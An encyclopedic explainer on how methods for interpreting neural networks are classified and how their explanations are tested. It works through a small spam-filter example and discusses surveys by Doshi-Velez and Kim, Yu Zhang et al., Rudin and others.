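# How methods for interpreting neural networks are classified and how their explanations are tested

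## What does it mean to interpret a neural network?

Interpretability research tries to explain to people why a trained machine learning model behaves as it does. It largely overlaps with explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) and usually studies neural networks, the models behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. The field grew quickly in the 2010s. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) reported that Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications on the subject from the preceding five years. Some of this work proposes ways to explain a model, and some examines how to tell whether an explanation is good. Researchers classify these two kinds of work separately.

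Older AI programs were easier to interpret. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. A neural network can't produce such a list because it has no hand-written rules, only a large collection of numbers produced by training.

### A small network, worked through

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. Adjustable numbers called weights determine which output each input produces. For example, a small classifier (a model whose output is a category) might sort email into spam and not spam. It has three inputs, called features: x₁ is the number of links in the message, x₂ is the number of exclamation marks, and x₃ is 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book and 0 otherwise.

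Between the input and the output sits a layer of two hidden neurons. Each one multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function. The one here is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. What comes out is the neuron's activation, the number it passes on to the next layer. The whole classifier fits on three lines:

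h₁ = σ(0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ − 3x₃ − 0.5)
h₂ = σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃ − 3)
y = σ(4h₁ + h₂ − 2)

Suppose a message has two links and two exclamation marks and comes from a known sender. The first hidden neuron's sum is −2.0 and its activation is about 0.12, the same values as in the worked example of a neuron in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. The second neuron's sum is 1.0 and its activation is 0.73. The output y is 0.31, a 31% chance of spam, so with a cut-off at 0.5 the message goes to the inbox. Without the sigmoids in the hidden layer, the two hidden neurons would reduce to a single weighted sum of the features, and the layer would add nothing.

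Training sets the weights. A developer starts from arbitrary values and runs the network on examples with known labels. The loss measures how far an output is from the correct label. A common loss for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In this example, the loss is 0.37 if the message was legitimate and 1.17 if it was spam. A gradient is a list of rates of change, in this case how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes these rates layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats, often millions of times.

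Many explanation methods also use gradients, but they hold the weights fixed and measure how fast the output changes as each *feature* changes. For the message above, the gradient is roughly 0.09 for links, 0.04 for exclamation marks and −0.23 for the known sender. One more link should therefore raise the spam score by about 0.09, and it does, from 0.31 to 0.40. But removing the sender from the address book raises the score by 0.49, to 0.81, about twice what the gradient suggests, because the gradient is the slope at one point and the slope changes as the features change.

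### Why people call it a black box

The spam filter's eleven weights and biases are all visible, so calling it a "black box" must mean that they are hard to interpret. A linear model has one weight per feature, which a reader can look up, and this is why Google calls most linear regression models highly interpretable. In the spam filter, the known sender has a weight of −3 in one hidden neuron and +1 in the other, and how much each neuron matters depends on the rest of the message. A patient person can still work this out with eleven numbers, but current language models have up to trillions.

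Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe the same difficulty in convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. Developers train these networks end to end, from pixels to label, and people can see the final output but have trouble following the logic behind it. A high test score does not show that the logic is sound. In one of their examples, a network labels photographs of faces for attributes such as "wearing lipstick". When experimenters masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the lipstick score hardly changed. The network had learned to use other parts of the face, such as the eyes, that were correlated with lipstick in the training images.

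A medical example shows how such a shortcut could harm patients. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), a conference tutorial based largely on their paper, describes models from the 1990s that predicted a patient's probability of death. One pattern in these models was that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia. Doctors consider pneumonia patients with asthma high-risk and treat them aggressively, so these patients do well in the records. A hospital that relied on the prediction might give them less care, even though they had survived because they got more. A doctor could object to this pattern because it appeared as a readable rule linking "has asthma" to "lower risk", but could not have done so if it had been spread over thousands of weights.

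Researchers disagree about how opaque neural networks still are in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters (weights and biases), and that the field misread early evidence that networks were hopelessly tangled. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which had mainly pursued a full understanding of the mechanisms inside networks, now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it out, so reading their text catches less. The two positions are partly compatible, because even if Cammarata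 is right about neurons, researchers still have to work out how a very large number of understandable parts produce a particular output.

### What counts as interpretable

Much of the field repeats Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They based it on the Merriam-Webster dictionary's entry for "interpret", and Google's glossary now has a nearly identical sentence. The definition is loose, but it refers to a human, so a claim that a model is interpretable is partly a claim about people, and mathematics alone cannot establish it.

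Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe when explanations are needed. Software that sorts letters by postal code can do without them, and so can a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and used the system long enough to trust it. Explanations are needed when the people who set up the problem could not specify all of it, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which can be measured. Engineers can quantify the error in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or encode everything a lender means by "fair". If people can see the reasons behind an output, they can at least check those reasons against what they failed to specify.

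The word "explain" is itself hard to define. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that "a formal definition of explanation remains elusive", and they find no agreement in philosophy or psychology. One tradition treats an explanation as a kind of logical proof, in which general laws and particular facts entail the thing to be explained. Another requires a mechanism, and a further proposal counts even understanding that a person cannot put into words. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose collecting data on which explanations help which people with which tasks, and basing working definitions on the results.

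The gap remains nearly a decade later. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) write the goal as an ordinary training problem with a constraint: find the weights that minimise the loss, subject to the model being "interpretable" for some recipient h. They note that how to state this constraint formally is an open question. Their own answer covers a recipient with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it does for the recipient, the model's output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in ways the recipient can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement even if every condition is clear. This definition is more exact than the dictionary one. It is also relative, since a different recipient calls for different premises and so for a different theory,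 which Barbiero and colleagues compare to changing Euclid's postulates and getting another geometry.

Researchers disagree about how "interpretability" and "explainability" are related. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some writers treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others reverse the order, and others use the words interchangeably. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) instead defines interpretability as understanding how a model gets from input to output, and explainability as connecting what it has learned to knowledge of the domain, in this case physics. This distinction is useful to a physicist who wants to know whether a network has rediscovered a conservation law, but the main classifications of methods and tests do not depend on it.

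### Method, explanation and test

The method that produces an explanation, the explanation itself, and the test of whether it is any good are confused with one another more often than the two words are. For the spam filter, the method is to freeze the weights and compute the gradient of the spam score with respect to each feature. The explanation is the resulting set of numbers for one message, 0.09, 0.04 and −0.23, perhaps drawn as a bar chart. One test could be to remove the sender from the address book and compare the actual change in score with the change the numbers imply. Another could be to show an office worker the bar chart and ask how the filter would treat the same message from a stranger.

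Those two tests can give different results. The numbers correctly show that the sender matters most and in which direction it has an effect, so the office worker could well guess that a stranger's message looks more like spam. But the size of the effect is off by about half. Whether the explanation is still good depends on what somebody wants to use it for.

Researchers have often called models interpretable without testing whether people understand them. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a common routine in which researchers declare a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few features or short lists of rules, and then present an algorithm that finds good models within the class. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this attitude "you'll know it when you see it" and criticize it only mildly, since such models do look reasonable to the people who have to read them. Their complaint is that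 it leaves comparisons between kinds of models unresolved. For example, we can't tell by intuition or by counting parts whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that makes decisions by comparison with a few typical examples.

The word "explanation" adds to the confusion because it can mean either the activity of explaining or its result. Zhong finds both senses in philosophy, cognitive science and social psychology, and observes that schemes for evaluating explanations do not specify how a method generates them. Likewise, classifying a method correctly does not show whether its explanations are faithful to the model or whether anyone understands them.

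There are two kinds of taxonomy. A taxonomy of methods sorts methods and their explanations by when the method acts, what access to the model it needs, how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers and what form the explanation takes. A taxonomy of evaluation sorts tests by whether people take part and how close their task is to the real one.

### The two central works

The standard way to classify tests of explanations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a February 2017 position paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. It divides tests into application-grounded, human-grounded and functionally-grounded ones. The paper also lists properties of explanations that might matter to a reader, such as how many pieces an explanation has and what the pieces are, but it reports no experiments and presents these properties as hypotheses to test.

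*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, by Yu Zhang, Peter Tiňo, Aleš Leonardis and Ke Tang (*IEEE Transactions on Emerging Topics in Computational Intelligence*, 2021), defines interpretability somewhat more strictly than Doshi-Velez and Kim do. It classifies methods along three dimensions: whether a method intervenes in training, what type of explanation it gives, and how much the explanation covers, from a single prediction ("local") to the whole model ("global"). On evaluation, the survey mostly summarises others' proposals, including Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 division.

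Doshi-Velez and Kim use "local" and "global" to describe the explanation a person needs, while the 2021 survey uses them to describe the explanation a method provides. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, a rejected loan applicant needs a local explanation of one decision, and a scientist studying how galaxies form needs a global explanation of the general pattern. A method may therefore provide a different kind of explanation from the one a person needs, and neither label alone is enough to detect the mismatch.

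The lipstick example comes from a February 2018 survey by Quanshi Zhang and Song-Chun Zhu of the University of California, Los Angeles, which is separate from Yu Zhang's survey. Zhang and Zhu cover only visual interpretability, chiefly what the middle layers of convolutional networks represent and how to train networks whose middle layers are easier to interpret. They list six directions of research but do not build a general classification. Yu Zhang's survey includes as an example one of Quanshi Zhang's own methods, which pushes each filter in a late layer to respond to a single part of an object, so "Zhang et al." in this literature can refer to either researcher's work.

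## What makes a method post-hoc, local or model-specific?

Computing the gradient of the spam score for one message is a post-hoc, local and model-specific method. It is post-hoc because it works on a finished model that wasn't designed to supply the explanation, local because the explanation holds only for that message, and model-specific because it requires access to the model's internals, not just the ability to run it. Any method can be examined in these three ways, though some don't fit the categories clearly.

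### When does the method act?

A post-hoc method explains a model after training and leaves it unchanged. In Yu Zhang's survey, a method is active if it requires a change to the network's architecture or training, and passive (the survey's word for post-hoc) if it doesn't. Computing a gradient is post-hoc because it leaves the spam filter unchanged. Retraining the filter with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, so that fewer connections matter, would be active, and the new filter might sort some messages differently.

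This side effect is the main practical reason for the distinction. In *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) call the two kinds "model-based" and "post hoc". They relate them to predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. A post-hoc method can improve only descriptive accuracy, because the model is already fixed. A model-based method also improves descriptive accuracy but may reduce predictive accuracy, so they recommend it mainly where the underlying relationship is fairly simple. In one of their examples, a learning algorithm used the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat to produce a list of seven if-then rules that predicted strokes with competitive accuracy.

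Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had earlier drawn a similar line according to what people want to know. Transparency concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation concerns what else the model can tell us. Lipton separated three senses of transparency:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time.
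- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will settle on a unique solution.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Linear models have algorithmic transparency, but one with thousands of features is not simulatable. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The weights of a decomposable model can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

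Lipton warned that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is "not absolute". Some models are hard to place because their built-in explanations cover only part of the computation. For example, some older language networks have an attention layer, which gives each position in a sentence a weight and passes on the weighted sum. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a built-in explanation because the architecture itself produces the weights. But earlier layers have already mixed information between positions, so a high weight at a word's position doesn't necessarily mean that the word mattered. Networks that classify by comparison with typical training examples, called prototypes, have the same weakness, because opaque layers compute the features that the network compares.

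Other models output a reason in words along with each prediction. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which presents a taxonomy and software toolkit from IBM, puts these "self-explaining" models in a separate branch. Developers train such a model to give reasons, so the method is active, but the model's internal workings may be no easier to understand than those of any other network.

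A decision tree that imitates a network is a post-hoc explanation of it as long as the network makes the decisions. If a hospital retires the network and uses the tree instead, the same tree becomes an interpretable model, so the classification depends on which model is in use.

### How many inputs does the explanation cover?

A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. We can tell them apart by changing the input and checking whether the explanation still applies. For the message with two links from a known sender, the gradient for links was 0.09. For a message from a stranger with ten links and no exclamation marks, it is about 0.001, because the spam score is already 0.95 and another link hardly changes it. The gradient is therefore a local explanation. Lipton notes that saliency maps, which show the most influential parts of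 an image, are also local, because moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

The spam filter is small enough to have an exact global explanation too, a rule that holds for every possible message. Each link in a message counts for two points and each exclamation mark for one. With the cut-off at 0.5, the filter marks a stranger's message as spam if it has at least 2 points, and a known sender's message if it has at least 10. The rule leaves out the filter's score, so it doesn't distinguish a message that barely crosses the cut-off from one that scores far above it.

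*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) builds this distinction into a list of four problems. "Model explanation" means finding an understandable model that imitates the whole black box. "Outcome explanation" means giving only the reasons for a particular output. "Inspection" means displaying some property of the black box, such as how its output varies with one feature. "Transparent box design" means training an understandable model from the start. The list therefore combines how much of the model is explained with whether the model is understandable from the start or explained afterwards. The survey also classifies methods by the type of explanation tool ("explanator"), black box and data. Yu Zhang's survey criticizes the list of explanators for putting decision trees, which are a form of explanation, beside sensitivity analysis, which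 is a way of producing one.

The boundary between local and global explanations is not firm. A whole decision tree is a global explanation, and the path one input takes through it is a local one. Researchers can also average local scores over a dataset to get a global ranking of features. Murdoch and colleagues note that a feature's importance can vary between examples, so such an average loses information. For this reason, Yu Zhang's survey adds a "semi-local" category for groups of similar inputs.

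Some models are interpretable by design but only locally. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe personalised versions of a medical scoring system in which a patient's risk is a sum of whole-number points. A reader can follow any one patient's score, but the scoring rules differ between patients, so no single scoring table applies to everyone.

Activation maximisation is a global method, although it can look local because it produces a single picture. It alters an image step by step until a chosen neuron or class responds strongly. The resulting picture is artificial and suggests what the neuron or class responds to in general, but it does not explain the prediction for any real photograph. Murdoch and colleagues therefore treat the method as dataset-level, their term for global.

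### What access does the method need?

A model-agnostic method needs only to send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while a model-specific method needs the internals of a certain kind of model. A method is model-agnostic if someone could apply it to a model behind a web page that shows only predictions. Arya and colleagues organise part of their toolkit this way, with "black-box" explainers that generally call only the prediction function and "white-box" explainers that generally need access to internals such as the loss function.

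This distinction is older than the current field. In the 1990s, researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained neural networks. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified these techniques partly by "translucency", meaning how far a technique looks inside the network. Decompositional techniques analyse individual neurons and combine the results. Pedagogical techniques treat the network as a single unit and learn rules from its inputs and outputs. Eclectic techniques do some of both. The scheme became known as the "ADT taxonomy", after its authors' initials, and *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) still used that name.

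Someone could find the spam filter's points rule with either a pedagogical or a decompositional approach. Using the pedagogical approach, they would send the filter messages with different numbers of links and exclamation marks and note where the decision changes. Using the decompositional approach, they would start from the weights and notice that a link counts exactly twice as much as an exclamation mark in both hidden neurons.

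Guidotti and colleagues connect the older terms to the newer ones by treating pedagogical techniques as model-agnostic. A pedagogical technique uses nothing specific to neural networks, so it works on any black box, even if its inventors had only one kind in mind. Their example is Trepan, a 1996 method that builds a decision tree by querying a neural network as often as it needs to. The original work presented Trepan as a method for neural networks, but it is model-agnostic by this rule.

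Some model-specific methods work on far more models than others. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) calls saliency maps model-specific because they work only on neural networks and other models with usable gradients. That still includes nearly all of modern deep learning, whereas other methods need a particular type of layer. The label describes the procedure rather than the explanation it produces. Computing the exact gradient of the spam score requires the weights, but adding one link and measuring how much the score changes gives almost the same number without them.

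Model-agnostic methods also have requirements. Guidotti and colleagues point out that it matters whether a user can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and whether the user knows all the features the model uses. They found too little research on either point to include it in their classification.

### Five methods compared

The three properties are largely independent, as five well-known methods show. Grad-CAM uses the internals of a convolutional network to highlight the regions of an image that raised the score for a class. LIME fits a small linear model to a black box's outputs on altered copies of one input. The other three are activation maximisation, a prototype network, and a decision tree learned from input-output pairs, as in Trepan.

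| Method | When does it act? | How many inputs does it cover? | What access does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | After training (post-hoc) | One (local) | Internals (model-specific) |
| LIME | After training (post-hoc) | One (local) | Inputs and outputs (model-agnostic) |
| Activation maximisation | After training (post-hoc) | All (global) | Internals (model-specific) |
| Decision tree from input-output pairs | After training (post-hoc) | All (global) | Inputs and outputs (model-agnostic) |
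| Prototype network | Built in (active) | One at a time, though all predictions share the same prototypes | Its own architecture (model-specific) |

The four post-hoc methods include every combination of coverage and access, so a local method may or may not need the weights. Active methods, by contrast, can rarely be model-agnostic because they change a particular architecture or training process. Madsen and colleagues therefore infer that a method is probably a built-in explanation if it works on only one specific model.

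### Should interpretable models replace post-hoc explanations?

The field's main dispute is over whether to explain a black box after training or use a model that is interpretable from the start. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not use explained black boxes for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment when they could use an interpretable model instead.

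Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors, which US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced a model with only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. The longer COMPAS form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the completed forms will contain an error.

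Rudin's other main argument, about faithfulness, is that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it. For example, the points rule for the spam filter reproduces every decision, so an office that needs only the decisions could delete the network and use the rule. An explanation that matches most of the time leaves the user unsure when to trust it, and it can get the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, which a linear model could easily confuse with race.

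This argument works best against surrogates, which are simpler models that imitate a black box. It applies less well to gradients, which are exact for the input in question and aren't copies of the model. Rudin separately objects that gradient methods leave out too much. In one of the paper's illustrations, the highlighted evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the evidence that it shows a flute.

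Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021), Rudin and colleagues would require deployers to show that no interpretable model is nearly as accurate, and they expect that black boxes would rarely meet this requirement.

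The best reply is that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Hatherley and colleagues observe that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, yet patients rely on them. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system also supplied saliency maps. They acknowledge other experiments in which explanations made teams less accurate, so the benefit depends on the setting. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a related argument for science, where a rough explanation can suggest a hypothesis that researchers then test. An error there wastes an experiment, but a judge who relies on a wrong explanation has no such check, so this defence does not answer much of Rudin's argument about courts.

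Defenders of post-hoc methods also point out that interpretable models are sometimes worse. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of meaningful features, but no short list of rules can translate a document. Madsen and colleagues add that many companies lack the expertise to build custom interpretable models, so they choose between a simple model that isn't competitive and an off-the-shelf network they must explain afterwards. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for understanding and changing language models, reports that models designed to be interpretable still typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

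Supporters of interpretable models can answer that few developers have tried to build them at scale. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys designs that suggest transparency and scale are compatible. The company Guide Labs has since tested the idea with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The company labelled over a trillion tokens (word pieces) of text with more than 33,000 concepts. It then added a layer, between the main network and the output, that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions, many from named concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models covering a thousandfold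 range of computing power, adding the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow as computing power increased.

These results weaken the claim that interpretability by design must fail at scale, though the comparison was with open models of similar size, not the strongest commercial systems. Only part of the model is interpretable, a limitation that Madsen and colleagues described in 2024. A reader can see how much each concept contributed to a word, but an ordinary transformer, the standard network behind language models, still determines which concepts are active. Explaining that step would require a post-hoc method.

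## How does the survey by Zhang et al. classify explanations of neural networks?

In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Yu Zhang and colleagues start from Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability. They add that explanations should ideally be logical if-then rules, or something a person could turn into such rules, and that understandable terms should come from knowledge of the task's domain or from common knowledge.

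The condition that explanations use understandable terms matters because networks usually work on raw data. An image network receives pixels, but a pixel-by-pixel explanation of a photograph would be of little use, so explanations refer to patches of the image or to visual concepts such as colours, textures and parts of objects. A language network receives lists of numbers that stand for words, and an explanation refers to the words. In genetics, the raw input is a long sequence, in which biologists look for short recurring patterns called motifs. The spam filter's features are already understandable, so it is easier to explain than a network that processes a message character by character.

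The condition that explanations be rules is only an ideal. A heat map laid over a photograph is not a rule, but a viewer can turn it into one by thinking "the network chose this class because of that part". Yu Zhang and colleagues call such explanations implicit and, strictly speaking, incomplete, because a person has to supply the rule.

### The three dimensions

The classification has three dimensions. Two of them, whether a method is post-hoc or active and whether its explanation is local, semi-local or global, came up in the previous section. The other is the type of explanation, and Yu Zhang and colleagues put the types in order of "explanatory power". From least to most powerful, with the spam filter as the example, they are:

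- Examples, such as a past message that the filter treats in nearly the same way.
- Attribution, such as the gradient's scores for the three features.
- Hidden semantics, such as the observation that the first hidden neuron responds to messages from strangers with many links.
- Rules, such as the points rule that reproduces every decision.

Yu Zhang and colleagues treat the type and the coverage of an explanation as ordered scales, whereas earlier surveys had mostly listed kinds of explanation without ordering them. The scales allowed them to plot the papers they reviewed in a three-dimensional chart and look for regions with few papers. They cover networks that classify or predict, including few recurrent networks, and refer readers elsewhere for networks that generate images.

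### The overview table and its gaps

The survey classifies methods by two kinds of engagement, four types of explanation and three degrees of coverage. This gives 24 combinations, and the survey includes methods for 14 of them. The table below shows one method for each of those 14.

| | Local | Semi-local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, rules | CEM: which features must be present or absent for this prediction | Anchors: an if-then rule that holds for similar inputs | Trepan: a decision tree that imitates the network |
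| Post-hoc, hidden semantics | None, though attribution methods could be adapted | None | Network Dissection: matches hidden units to visual concepts |
| Post-hoc, attribution | LIME: a small linear model fitted around one input | Integrated gradients: scores relative to a reference input | TCAV: how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as "zebra" to stripes |
| Post-hoc, examples | Influence functions: the training examples that most affected a prediction | None | None |
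| Active, rules | None | Regional tree regularisation: keeps the network close to a small tree within each region of inputs | Tree regularisation: keeps the whole network close to one small tree |
| Active, hidden semantics | None | None | "One filter, one concept": trains each filter to respond to one pattern |
| Active, attribution | ExpO: trains the network so that local scores are faithful and stable | None | Dual-net: a second network picks the features that matter across a population |
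| Active, examples | None | None | Prototype layer: classifies by similarity to learned typical cases |

The active half of the classification contains only eight methods, compared with more than forty in the post-hoc half. Yu Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have underexplored active methods, and that making a network interpretable without harming its performance is still an open problem. They also say that most global rule extraction dates from the early years of neural networks, when datasets were small. Because a single decision tree is unlikely to imitate a modern deep network faithfully, recent work on rules has moved towards local and semi-local explanations.

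Zhang et al. also suggest that future work explain networks in terms closer to the task, which would make the explanations more informative. Researchers have many ways to construct explanations, but the terms they use are still simple, mostly patches and words.

An empty cell can reflect the survey's categories or scope rather than a gap in research. Yu Zhang and colleagues list no local methods for hidden semantics partly because they define it as global, although they also note that many attribution methods could explain a hidden neuron's response to a single input. They leave the cell for post-hoc, global explanation by example empty because the general method they mention for choosing representative examples was not designed for deep networks. One of the prototype networks in the global column can also show which prototypes match which parts of a single image, so it could fill the empty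 local cell beside it. The shortage of active methods is a more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on how these categories are divided.

### Is a comparison with a reference semi-local?

The semi-local column has only eight entries, and three of them were put there for a questionable reason. Yu Zhang and colleagues call an explanation semi-local if it covers a group of similar inputs. Anchors fits this description. For the spam filter, it might produce the rule "if the sender is in the address book and the message has at most four links and one exclamation mark, it is not spam", which holds for many similar messages.

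Integrated gradients, LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) and DeepLIFT are in the same column because they compare the input with a reference, or baseline, such as a black image. Yu Zhang and colleagues consider these explanations semi-local because users can choose different references depending on what they want to explain.

The spam filter shows why this doesn't follow. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. If the reference for the message with two links and two exclamation marks from a known sender is an empty message from an unknown sender, the scores are 0.22 for links, 0.11 for exclamation marks and −0.41 for the sender. They add up to −0.08, which is the message's spam score (0.31) minus the reference's (0.39). If the reference is instead an empty message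 from a *known* sender, the scores are 0.11, 0.06 and 0. The sender's score is 0 because that feature is the same in both messages.

The reference changes the question from "why this score and not a stranger's?" to "why this score and not an empty message's?", but either answer applies to only one message. A message with ten links would need new scores in both cases. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also define attribution as explaining the prediction at one input relative to a baseline. They add that when the baseline's own score is near zero, as it is for a black image in most image networks, a reader can ignore the baseline and treat the scores as dividing up the output. The explanation then looks like an ordinary local one.

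The survey also applies its reasoning unevenly. Shapley values use a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. The survey puts them in the local column, although they compare the prediction with the average output over all possible inputs. Occlusion, which hides part of the input and measures the effect, is in the same column. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) tests a version of occlusion that replaces one feature at a time with zero, which is also a reference.

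Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP gives the same scores as multiplying each feature by its gradient if every activation function in the network is a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The survey's formula for gradient times input contains no reference, so by the survey's reasoning the same scores would be semi-local if computed by LRP but local if computed as gradient times input.

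A better argument for putting integrated gradients in the middle relies on a different meaning of "local". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the method as a middle ground between local and global *perturbations*, meaning small and large changes to the input. Integrated gradients covers every point on the path from the input to the reference, rather than only the tiny changes covered by the plain gradient.

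Ancona and colleagues call all methods that use a reference "global". They give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Locally, the second investment matters more, since each extra dollar there adds $10 to the final capital. For someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, however, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Both answers concern one investor, so an attribution that is "global" in Ancona's sense can be a local explanation in the survey's sense. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts Ancona's usage and notes that it differs from another usage in the literature.

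It would be clearer to keep "semi-local" for explanations like Anchors and to report the reference separately. The reference needs reporting anyway, because *Best of both worlds* (2021) cites warnings that the scores may change with the choice of reference. It lists several candidates for images, including all-zero, all-one, noisy, average and median references.

### Where does access to the model fit?

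Yu Zhang and colleagues subdivide two categories by whether a method needs the network's internals, but do not make this one of the survey's dimensions. They divide global rule extraction into decompositional methods, which use the network's internals, and pedagogical methods, which do not. They divide post-hoc attribution into gradient-related and model-agnostic methods, and point out that the two divisions are similar.

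The survey treats access to the weights only as a subdivision, so LIME shares a cell with plain gradients, even though only gradients require the weights. Someone without access to the weights can't use the overview table to choose a method. Leaving access out of the table matters less for active methods, which have to change the network anyway, and for hidden semantics, which is about the internals. It is also easier to defend in a survey of neural networks alone than in one covering every kind of black box. Yu Zhang and colleagues do mention that methods using internal information are usually more efficient.

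### How fair are its criticisms of earlier surveys?

The survey offers its dimensions as an improvement on two earlier classifications. One of these, *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), separates methods that explain how a network processes data from methods that explain how it represents data internally, and puts networks built to produce their own explanations in a third category. Yu Zhang and colleagues object that this groups linear proxies, such as LIME's, with rule extraction as proxy methods, even though a linear proxy is local, extracted rules are usually global, and the two produce different kinds of explanation.

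The objection is partly right. Gilpin and colleagues put both under processing, and they describe an explanation of processing as an answer to why a particular input leads to a particular output. That question is local, while a tree extracted from the whole network explains much more than one output. But they discuss linear proxies, decision trees and rule extraction under separate headings, and they describe LIME as a local model that holds near an input. They noticed the difference but chose not to classify by it, because they wanted categories that would suggest how to evaluate each method.

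The complaint that Guidotti and colleagues mix explanations with ways of producing them is more convincing. Their eight "explanators" are decision trees, rules, feature importance, saliency masks, sensitivity analysis, partial dependence plots, prototypes and neuron activation. Their summary table lists Grad-CAM as a saliency mask and LIME as feature importance, both for explaining an outcome, but integrated gradients as sensitivity analysis for inspecting a black box. Yet all three can produce a picture showing which regions of a photograph mattered. Yu Zhang and colleagues classify all three as attribution, which makes it easier to see that they are alternatives to one another.

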